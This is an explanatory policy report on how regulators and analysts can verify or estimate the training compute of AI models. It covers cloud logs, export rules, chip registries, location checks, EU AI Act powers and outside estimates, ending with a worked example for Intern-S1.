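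A chip's counters for each number format can distinguish a simulation, such as a weather model, from neural network training, because most simulations need long, precise numbers while AI training mostly uses short ones. At a scientific facility, the counters could identify the AI training within a mixed allocation when the scheduler log is unclear. However, recording the formats that one customer uses is unusually detailed monitoring, and Heim and colleagues think a host would have to describe this in its terms of service.

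Software can learn these patterns. Researchers trained programs on a public dataset of more than 3,000 AI jobs from an MIT computing cluster, and the programs identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job used. The test was easier than a regulator's task would be, because the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

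An error rate of 5% would also be a serious problem. Suppose a host screens 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that the law covers. Software that is wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 of the others, so five flags in six would be false. A false flag matters less if the host first asks the customer for an explanation. Heim and colleagues propose that customers declare in advance what a large reservation is for, and that the host check the declaration with the software and follow up on doubtful cases.

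A customer could disguise a training run by slowing it down, adding pointless traffic or using unusual number formats. All three waste computing time, which is expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. An institute with a free allocation doesn't pay for the wasted time, so the expense deters it less than it would a company, but the run and the waste must both fit within the node-hours it was granted.

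### What a customer check reveals about a university

In a know-your-customer check, the host establishes who its customer is and what the computing is for. Banks run similar checks to prevent money laundering, and for risky customers they also look for the person or company that ultimately owns the account holder. Heim and colleagues think such checks are feasible for AI because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

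In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify all their foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. The check would have covered a Swiss university that rented American servers, but not a university in Ohio. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the training reports.

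Export law now requires narrower checks. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in somebody else's data centre. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a company headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 chips. This agrees with the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

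At 40% utilisation, chips worth 12 million TPP would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The rule therefore covers customers of about the right size for a training count. But it limits processing speed and doesn't require anyone to count operations or report a FLOP total.

The checks are mainly about ownership. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier has to assume the worst, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Federal Register conditions from January 2026 similarly require approved buyers in China to screen out unauthorised remote users.

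A public university has no parent company, so an ownership check wouldn't show that an industrial partner chose the training data or will receive the weights. The November rule goes further by also covering customers who train models for restricted companies. If a European university rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese company, the supplier would need a licence even though the account holder is European. It is less clear from the lawyers' summaries whether a Chinese university counts as a restricted user. Katten refers to companies, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers more broadly to entities.

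Credit programmes make the check even weaker. A host normally learns something about a customer from their bank account or credit card, but a team that spends donated credits may not need either. The programme's administrator may have opened the account, and ten teams at one university may each have a separate one. If each team used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train the same model, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP, but the host might see only ten small customers.

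Hosts could fill most of the gaps in their records by also asking each team who directs the training, who will hold the weights, how much total compute it expects to use, and which other hosts it uses. National computing centres already ask for some of this when researchers apply for machine time, so they often know more about a project than a cloud company does. A host can't confirm every answer, but a false written answer is much easier to act on than a missing one.

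### Following a chip from sale to rack

The hypothetical university described earlier trained its model on 1,000 donated GPUs in a national laboratory. Suppose the laboratory is outside the United States and a regulator wants to trace those chips.

The earliest record would be an export licence, if the shipment needed one. A licence names an approved buyer and destination, and the buyer may sign an end-user statement, a promise about who will use the chips and for what. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, Wise describes May 2026 guidance that applies the licence requirement to buyers headquartered in restricted countries, wherever they take delivery. Most European laboratories aren't in that group, so a regulator may find no licence for their chips.

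Buyers can break the promises they make in a statement. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Even honest paperwork doesn't show remote use, so a chip can stay where its licence says while somebody else uses it from another place. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of diverting chips, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

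A chip registry would track each chip after delivery. Heim and colleagues discuss one in which owners must report every sale and transfer of an advanced chip. For the 1,000 donated GPUs, the entries should list the chip company, the university and the national laboratory, in that order. The registry would have to cover gifts and loans as well as sales, or it would leave out the donation.

No such registry exists, but the November rule creates something close to one for a few countries. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. American-owned recipients are exempt if the parties file monthly reports listing the product, quantity, total processing performance (TPP), destination and end users, according to the National Law Review. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there must disclose their GPU imports and power use,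 The Vanguard USA reports.

A regulator can use the number of chips at a site to calculate the most operations the site could perform. The 1,000 GPUs, with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, could perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. If the university had reported 5 × 10^24 for that month, it must have used other chips, used a faster number format or made an arithmetic error.

#### Checking where a chip is

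Location verification tests whether a chip is still near its registered address. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals travel more slowly than light on real networks, so the chip is usually much closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

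The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some check of this kind for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's version didn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Text from that version quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would accept periodic on-site audits instead and give the government a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an institution could move chips before an audit it expects. The objection is sound, but surprise inspections would largely solve the problem.

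The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In March, the chip industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account is second-hand and Nvidia didn't confirm it, but the company has since announced that it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its own tracking software.

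A location check would mainly help confirm the capacity ceiling, by showing that a laboratory with 1,000 registered chips hasn't quietly received 5,000 more from elsewhere. Even a perfect check wouldn't give a FLOP figure. The check also fails on isolated networks, such as those in classified laboratories, where chips can't answer a signal from the internet and an inspector would need to count them in person.

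#### Logs inside the chip

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the only record in this chain that would show what a chip had computed. Software built into the chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector could later retrieve. The developer would keep a detailed record of its training runs and, to pass an inspection, would have to show that one of its declared runs produced the snapshot. The design also depends on tracking chips from the factory, because otherwise a developer could train on chips that nobody inspects.

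Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a secret run used 5% of the chips at a site and left a snapshot on each, a random sample of 60 chips would include at least one of those chips 95% of the time. If the run used 38%, a sample of 10 would include one 99% of the time. Verifying what a snapshot came from is harder, because an inspector has to repeat part of the training and get a close enough result without learning the developer's secrets.

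Some existing chips, such as the H100, have a protected area that can certify facts about a job without exposing its code or data. A customer might use it to prove how much compute a run used, but Heim and colleagues found that this application had received little study and that nobody had fully tested such methods in ordinary commercial use.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

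| Record | What it can prove | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence and end-user statement | What the seller and buyer declared | Later moves and remote users | Law for restricted buyers and destinations |
| Customer-check records for remote access | Whether a restricted owner is behind an account | No FLOP total | US export rule, November 2026 |
| Monthly chip reports | Which chips went to which recipient | Only five countries | The same rule |
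| General chip registry | Who holds each chip | What it computes | Proposal |
| Location verification | That a chip is near its registered site | Who uses it | Bill; Nvidia will require its own software from some customers |
| On-chip training logs | That a chip held particular weights | Needs the developer's records too | Proposal |

Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clear authority over computing services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described it as proposed in mid-November. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and it had supported the bill, apparently assuming that it needed new powers. It then issued its rule without waiting for Congress, so a company challenging the rule in court has an obvious argument that BIS lacked the authority. The defence bill's AI Overwatch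 Act also has provisions against remote access by Chinese firms, so Congress may settle part of the question.

### What the EU can demand

The European Commission can use the AI Act instead of export law. Article 91 lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for wrong or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. Officials can also interview staff, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

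The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date is probably when the news became public, since Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives it as the day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests. She didn't name the companies.

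In some requests, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It sent others to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. By October, the Commission was reviewing replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). None of the published descriptions mentions a request for information about training compute.

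The Commission could make such a request, because the technical documentation that the Act requires includes the computing resources used in training. It would learn more by asking an institute for invoices, allocation letters and the host's usage statements than by asking for the FLOP total again. Open-source models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt from the documentation duty, so the institutes most likely to be just below the threshold may have no file ready to send.

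Article 91 requests go to the model's provider, so if a university trained its model at a national laboratory, the Commission can ask the university for the laboratory's logs but can't use this power to ask the laboratory directly. The Commission also has to know that the model exists, which is unlikely if the model never leaves the laboratory. Huxiu argues that the research exclusion may put such a model beyond these powers, although Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life.

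The Commission's new whistleblower tool could expose such a model. It lets staff report suspected violations in confidence, and a systems engineer at a computing centre would notice a training run that occupied half the machine for two months. The Commission has also added 38 people to the office that enforces the Act, but they cover every provider and every duty, not only compute checks.

### Where the records stop

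Most large AI machines are outside the EU. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States alone had about three quarters of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset. When a European institute rents servers in Texas, the Commission can get the records only if the institute obtains them or the host cooperates. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could report large runs to the government of the customer's own country, under agreements between allies. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, which is a discouraging precedent, but a usage statement that lists only chips, hours and an institution's name should be easier to agree on because it contains little or no personal data.

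An institute can avoid much of the difficulty if its contract requires the host to issue a signed monthly statement of GPU-hours. The institute can then give that statement to any regulator, whatever country the servers are in.

The check is weakest when the host is also the developer. A national laboratory that trains its own model on its own machine produces both the scheduler log and the compute report, as does a large technology company using its own data centres. Heim and colleagues recommend outside inspection, protection for whistleblowers and stricter rules for such cases. Public laboratories are easier to check because a funding ministry or an allocation committee has usually approved the machine time, and other users notice when their jobs wait in the queue. This evidence is less exact than a cloud bill, but it comes from people other than the developer.

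Several hosts may also split a run, as in the consortium example. If a run is slightly above a threshold, two hosts are enough to keep each part below it. Heim and colleagues argue that evading a threshold this way is impractical because a next-generation model would need more than ten providers, but that number applies to a run ten times the size of the threshold.

Centres would do better to record speed as well as total compute. A centre that delivered 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 20 days would have given the project about 5,900 H100s at 40% utilisation. At that rate the run would pass 10^25 FLOP in 50 days, so the centre has good reason to ask where the project went next. The project's checkpoint log would show which machine it used next, and the regulator could add up the compute used at each centre without the centres sharing customer data with one another.

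### Registering every large cluster

All these checks work better if a regulator already knows which machines exist. A cluster register would list each large group of connected AI chips, with its location, operator and chip count. It would include clusters regardless of whether a company, a university or a ministry runs them, so nobody would have to decide in advance whether the work was commercial, academic or civilian.

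The revoked American executive order had a similar requirement, but its threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. By the calculation above, 38,000 H100s could have reached the order's 10^26-operation reporting threshold in 90 days without appearing on the list.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a far stricter version. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, whatever its owner's purpose, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

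Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers. At 40% utilisation, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. MIRI sets the threshold this low because it wants to prevent large training runs, and small unregistered clusters could otherwise be combined into a large one. Training the public Apertus 70B model would have been illegal under MIRI's limits, because it used almost seven times the maximum compute.

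Academics would have the most reason to object to a limit of 16 chips. Many research groups have fewer than that, but almost any shared university cluster has more, and its staff would have to declare it, admit inspectors and report changes. Supporters can reply that the host would do this once for all its users and already keeps an inventory for insurance and maintenance. This reply is convincing for registration but much less so for continuous monitoring, which would take up a larger share of a small college's budget than of Microsoft's.

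A register intended only to support the existing thresholds could start much higher. About 800 H100s at 40% utilisation can reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, and about 8,000 can reach 10^26. A register starting at 800 H100s would include every cluster that could cross the EU threshold alone within a year, and 800 is close to the 12 million TPP that American exporters already have to watch for. A typical academic team with four GPUs would have nothing to file. Exempting smaller clusters would mean that the register misses a run spread over several of them.

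Privacy is a stronger objection to workload monitoring than to registration. Job records can reveal unpublished research, and a medical project's name alone may be sensitive. A register lists machines and needs no job records. For workload monitoring, Heim and colleagues propose that hosts keep detailed usage data themselves and report it only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That protects most users if the law defines reasonable grounds and limits how long hosts keep the data.

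Companies also treat the size and location of their clusters as trade secrets, because competitors could use them to infer when a new model is coming. A regulator can keep the entries confidential, as tax offices do with accounts, and many companies announce their largest data centres anyway. Military laboratories could file entries that only cleared officials in their own governments could read, but the objections already described apply to the foreign inspectors that MIRI's treaty would need.

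A national register with a threshold of about 800 chips is therefore the most realistic option. It would cost universities little, and a regulator could use it to identify which host to ask for logs. It would depend on operators declaring their machines honestly, so the regulator would still need a way to find large unregistered clusters.

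## Estimating compute from outside when nothing is reported

If an operator declares nothing and its host won't share logs, an analyst has to work from public evidence. The analyst usually identifies the machine, calculates the most compute it could have supplied, narrows that figure with evidence about the training run, and states a range. The result is typically uncertain by a factor of 2 to 10. That is precise enough to distinguish a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from one trained with 10^25, but not to show whether a model close to the EU's systemic-risk threshold has crossed it.

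### Finding the machine

The Top500, the best-known list of large computers, ranks supercomputers twice a year. Entry is voluntary, so the list has gaps. LineShine, a machine at China's National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, first appeared in June 2026, in first place, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). An analyst who had used the previous edition to set an upper limit on compute at Chinese public centres would have missed the largest machine. TOP500 (2026) reports no other big system from China in the November list, but there may be others that their owners didn't enter.

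The institute's own publications are often a better place to start. Scientific papers usually acknowledge the computing centre that supplied the machine time, and many describe the chips. Suppliers also often announce large sales, and public bodies have to advertise many of their purchases.

Searching by site alone can miss part of an institute's capacity. UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* describes three AI systems at Argonne National Laboratory besides the planned Solstice and Equinox. The partnership was also meant to give the department's researchers AI computing immediately, during construction. An upper limit based only on Solstice and Equinox would therefore not cover everything Argonne's researchers could train.

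Some operators publish a machine's speed without an exact number of chips. The analyst can then estimate that number by dividing the machine's speed by the speed of one chip, as long as both figures refer to the same number format. TechRadar did this for Lux, the new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Lux has a 64-bit peak of 317 petaflops (3.17 × 10^17 FLOP/s) and each of its AMD chips has one of 7.86 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which gives about 4,030 chips. For LineShine, TOP500 lists 13,789,440 cores and 304 cores per processor, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 45,360 processors.

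### Decoding advertised speeds

NVIDIA (2025) advertised a combined 2,200 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s) of "AI performance" for Solstice and Equinox, which were to have 110,000 Blackwell GPUs between them. That is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s per GPU. The announcement doesn't give the number format, and using this speed in the hardware formula would overstate the compute of most training runs about eightfold.

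Nvidia's datasheet for the GB200, a Blackwell product, shows where the eightfold difference comes from. The chip reaches 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s only with 4-bit numbers and sparsity, a feature that lets it skip half the multiplications when a model's weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. Without sparsity, the 4-bit peak is 10^16. The peak is 2.5 × 10^15 with 16-bit numbers and no sparsity, which is the better assumption for a training run whose settings are unknown. According to R&D World, Nvidia's totals for AI machines generally refer to these short formats, not to the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers.

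The factor of eight applies only to this generation of chips. gentic.news' *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science* reports that Solstice will now use 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's next generation, and reach 5,000 exaflops, which is 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s per chip. Nvidia's preliminary specifications for Rubin list about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the advertised figure is 12.5 times the 16-bit rate. Dividing by eight would make the 16-bit estimate more than 50% too high.

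The change of chip is plausible but not certain. The article is an AI-generated summary of an Nvidia blog post, although it quotes Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, by name. NVIDIA (2026) separately advertises more than 7 exaflops for a rack of up to 144 Rubin GPUs, or about 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s each. That matches the claimed speed of Solstice, so the arithmetic behind the claim is sound, but it doesn't confirm that Argonne has ordered the chips.

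### What a Top500 score measures

The Top500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, a test called High Performance Linpack. Chips differ greatly in how much faster they run with the shorter numbers that AI training mostly uses.

No single multiplier can turn a Top500 score into a training speed, because machines differ in how much they speed up with shorter numbers. LineShine scored 2.198 exaflops on the Top500's 64-bit test and 7.92 exaflops on a related benchmark that mixes long and short numbers. It came fourth on the mixed benchmark, behind three American machines, which IT-Online lists as El Capitan (16.7), Aurora (11.6) and Frontier (11.4). LineShine's mixed score was 3.6 times its 64-bit score, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan and 24.4 times for CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank.

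Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* attributes LineShine's small gain to its design, which uses general-purpose processors and no GPUs. Experts who spoke to Reuters also warned that first place didn't give China the world's fastest computer for AI work, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

The ranking can also understate a machine's capacity for AI training, as it probably does for Lux. Lux ranked 14th in November 2026 with a score of 220.79 petaflops, a tenth of LineShine's. But OLCF, which runs Lux, gives a peak of 20 exaflops for 8-bit training. If the 16-bit peak is half of that, as is usual on such chips, it is 10 exaflops, slightly more than LineShine achieved on the mixed benchmark. A theoretical peak isn't strictly comparable to a measured score, but the two machines are probably much closer in AI training speed than in the ranking.

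Advertisers sometimes mix the two kinds of figure. Buck called Solstice's 5,000 exaflops five times the whole Top500 combined, which implies a total of 1,000 exaflops for the list. The official scores must add up to less than about 506 exaflops, because only five of the 500 machines exceed one exaflop and none exceeds 2.2. Buck may have converted the whole list to short numbers first. With 64-bit numbers, Solstice's peak is about 3.5 exaflops, based on NVIDIA's figure of 5 petaflops per 144-GPU rack. That is 1.3 times LineShine's theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops.

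### Capacity ceilings for Equinox and Solstice

Once the number and type of chips are known, the ceiling is a short calculation. Equinox, the smaller machine, is to have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs. At 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each and 35% utilisation, it would perform:

10,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 8.75 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At that speed, a run would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 13 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 132 days. An analyst who used the advertised speed would calculate only 17 days for 10^26 FLOP, and might wrongly conclude that a one-month project on Equinox could pass the American state threshold.

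Under these assumptions, Equinox would perform 2.3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, which is a realistic limit. The strict limit is 2.6 × 10^26, which a developer could reach in theory by using 4-bit numbers and keeping every chip at its peak speed. No real run gets close to that, because training software still does part of the work in longer formats and chips spend time waiting. The strict limit is the right one for ruling a run out, since nobody can exceed it, but the realistic limit is far more useful for judging what probably happened.

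The table applies the same 35% utilisation to whole machines.

| Machine | Chips | 16-bit peak per chip (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | About 4,000 AMD MI355X | 2.5 × 10^15 | 33 days | 331 days | Running |
| Equinox | 10,000 Blackwell | 2.5 × 10^15 | 13 days | 132 days | No confirmed users |
| Solstice, as first announced | 100,000 Blackwell | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1.3 days | 13 days | Planned |
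| Solstice, as later reported | 100,000 Vera Rubin | 4 × 10^15 | 20 hours | 8 days | Planned |

Equinox's status is the least clear. An automated summary on gentic.news describes it as being set up, while undated pages from Argonne National Laboratory and its computing facility, ALCF, describe it as planned or in early development. Argonne hosts the machine and is better placed to know, so an analyst should enter zero training compute for Equinox until somebody reports using it. Argonne's researchers already have two older machines, Aurora and Polaris, which need their own ceilings.

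Assuming too early a start date can greatly overstate a machine's compute. TechRadar notes that Oak Ridge had planned to install Lux in early 2026, but the machine opened to users only in mid-November. Someone who assumed it had run at 35% utilisation since 1 March would have credited it with 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the opening date, nearly eight times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

A single project also rarely gets a whole public machine. A team using a tenth of Solstice's Blackwell version would need 13 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the same as a team using all of Equinox. An analyst who knows only which machine a project used should give the upper limit for the whole machine, then the estimates for a half, a tenth and a hundredth of it.

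### Evidence about the run

The ceiling depends only on the machine, so lowering it requires evidence about the model or the work. The errors below are rough working values for a developer that doesn't cooperate, except the benchmark figure, which comes from a test by Epoch AI.

| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Paper or model card with active parameters and tokens | Training compute | Factor of 1.3 |
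| Paper with chips and days | Training compute | Factor of 1.7 |
| Procurement notice with a chip count | Ceiling | Factor of 1.5, and months of delay |
| Power supply | Number of chips | Factor of 2 to 3 |
| Satellite images | Power supply and construction dates | Factor of 2 to 4 |
| Benchmark scores | Training compute | Factor of 2.2 on average, 5 or more for unusual models |

Papers and model cards (the short descriptions that developers publish with a model) are by far the best evidence. If one gives the number of parameters and training tokens, the analyst can estimate compute without identifying the machine. If it gives only the number of chips and days, the main uncertainty is utilisation, which has a published range of 20% to 60%, a factor of about 1.7 on either side of 35%. The most common trap is a paper that describes only the last stage of training, because the earlier stages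 may be described in a different organisation's paper.

#### Procurement notices

Procurement notices are useful because they often appear a year or more before the machine, but they describe only plans. Argonne's July 2026 request for a new AI centre, for example, gave figures of about 100,000 GPUs and $6 billion, according to Smith. That is $60,000 per GPU, a believable price if it includes the building, network and cooling. At $40,000 to $80,000 per GPU, $6 billion would buy 75,000 to 150,000 GPUs, so the two figures are consistent and a misprint is unlikely. However, both figures come from Argonne, and neither is evidence that any GPUs have been bought.

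CASC's *Response Letter* (2026) reproduces the title of the request, which refers only to an "AI Supercomputing Capability" and does not name Solstice or Equinox. An analyst who searches for either machine by name could therefore miss the request. Searching by site, supplier and notice number is safer.

#### Power and satellite images

A utility or planning authority usually has a record of a large cluster's grid connection. As a rough planning figure, a Blackwell GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, and an H100 needs about 1.4. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, Equinox would need about 20 megawatts, and Solstice would need about 200 if it used Blackwell GPUs.

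Working backwards from a power connection to compute is less precise. A 200-megawatt connection could supply 100,000 Blackwell GPUs with a combined 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 143,000 H100s with a peak of 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so not knowing the chip adds uncertainty of a factor of nearly 2. Operators also often reserve more power than they use, or share the connection with laboratories and offices, which adds further uncertainty.

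A site's electricity consumption over time is better evidence than the size of its power connection. The Apertus developers estimated that their main run of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP used 5 gigawatt-hours, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP per gigawatt-hour. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 7.4 gigawatt-hours on chips of the same generation, plus the electricity for cooling and other equipment. If a site's meter showed an increase of only 2 gigawatt-hours during a suspected run, the run would be very unlikely to have reached 10^25 FLOP. However, few sites publish such readings, and a simulation can use as much electricity as a training run.

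Satellite images can show new buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and a series of images can show when they were built. Epoch AI uses such images and building permits to track large data centres. An analyst can count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each to work out how much heat the site could remove, which is close to the power it could use. Each conversion (cooling to power, power to chips, and chips to FLOP) adds error.

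Imagery works much better for new sites than for old ones. A 200-megawatt machine would probably need a new building and electrical equipment, and an observer could follow the construction for months. But Argonne plans to put Equinox in an existing computing building, where an image might show a few extra cooling units or no change at all. Universities often reuse existing buildings too. An image also can't show whether a hall contains AI chips or a conventional supercomputer.

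#### Benchmark scores

If a model is public but its developer has disclosed neither its size nor its data, an analyst can still estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, using Epoch AI's method. An error as large as the one Epoch AI found for DeepSeek-V2 would mean that a model scoring like others trained with 10^25 FLOP might have used anywhere from about 2 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

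The error is likely to be larger for research institutes. A specialised chemistry model may score badly on general tests despite a large training run, which makes its compute look too low. A small model distilled from a larger one, or given a lot of reinforcement learning, can score far higher than its pre-training compute would suggest. The scores also reflect all the training behind the weights, including training by other organisations, so they can't show how much the institute itself did.

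### Combining errors and stating a range

An outside estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers, so their errors multiply too. Suppose the chip count is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, utilisation by 1.7 and the share of the machine's time by 2. If all three were off by that much in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 5.1, but this is unlikely if the errors are independent. In that case, the analyst can add the squares of the factors' logarithms, take the square root and exponentiate the result, which gives a combined factor of 2.6. A central estimate of 10^25 FLOP then becomes a range from 3.8 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^25.

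Epoch AI gives each entry in its database of models a label that represents a 90% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. "Confident" means within a factor of about 3, "Likely" within about 10 and "Speculative" within about 30. The labels are easy to use, but readers may expect "Confident" to mean a narrower range. A "Confident" estimate of 7 × 10^24 FLOP allows for anything from 2.3 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model could be above or below the systemic-risk threshold.

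To be confident that a model is above 10^25 FLOP, an analyst would need a central estimate of at least 3 × 10^25 if Epoch AI labels the estimate "Confident", or 10^26 if the label is "Likely". Models with estimates closer to the threshold should go into a separate list of undecided cases. The labels can't replace the Commission's requirement that a provider estimate its total compute to within 30%, because the provider has records that Epoch AI doesn't.

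### A Chinese institute's model

Intern-S1, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released in 2025, has enough published detail for an outside estimate. Its technical report, *Intern-S1* (2025), describes a scientific mixture-of-experts model that handles text and images and has 241 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active at a time. The laboratory combined Qwen3-235B, an existing language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an image-processing network of 6 billion parameters. It then trained the result on another 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them from scientific fields.

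The laboratory's own pre-training is the easiest part to estimate:

6 × 28 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is slightly too high, since text doesn't pass through the image network. With only the language model's 22 billion active parameters, the total is 6.6 × 10^23. An analyst can make this estimate without knowing which machine the laboratory used. Searching for a huge supercomputer would not have helped, because a thousand H100s at 35% utilisation could do even the larger amount in 28 days, which a major institute could easily manage.

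Most of the compute behind the weights came from Alibaba. Its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion training tokens:

6 × 22 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Together, Alibaba's and the laboratory's pre-training stages come to between 5.4 and 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Later training is harder to estimate. If it made up a fifth of the total, as one estimate suggests for DeepSeek's R1, the total would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba also used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of synthetic tokens. Each trillion would add about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP if a 72-billion-parameter model generated them, and more if Alibaba discarded some of the output.

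A reasonable range for all the compute behind the model is therefore 5 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, with about 10^24 or less from the laboratory's pre-training. The model is probably below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, though a large amount of discarded synthetic data could put it above. The laboratory's pre-training used about 18% as much compute as producing Qwen3 did, below the one-third limit at which the Commission would normally treat the laboratory as the provider of a modified model.

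The table shows how easily an outsider could get a different answer.

| What the analyst counts | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The laboratory's pre-training, active parameters | 6.6 to 8.4 × 10^23 |
| The laboratory's pre-training, all parameters | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Both organisations' pre-training, active parameters | 5.4 to 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Both organisations' pre-training, all parameters | 5.8 × 10^25 |

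The last figure is almost six times the EU threshold because of a single mistake, treating every expert as if it processed every token.

### Huge models with modest compute

An older Chinese project shows the most extreme gap between model size and compute. *BaGuaLu* (Ma, He, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes software for training mixture-of-experts models on the New Generation Sunway, a supercomputer that has never appeared on the Top500. The team trained models with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, using over 37 million processor cores. They reported that the system could handle 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain.

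The parameter count does not establish how much compute the project used, although it makes the project look far larger than any model in the EU's highest category. The result is a speed, and training compute also depends on how long the machine ran. At 10^18 FLOP/s, a full day of training would use 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the EU's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 116 days.

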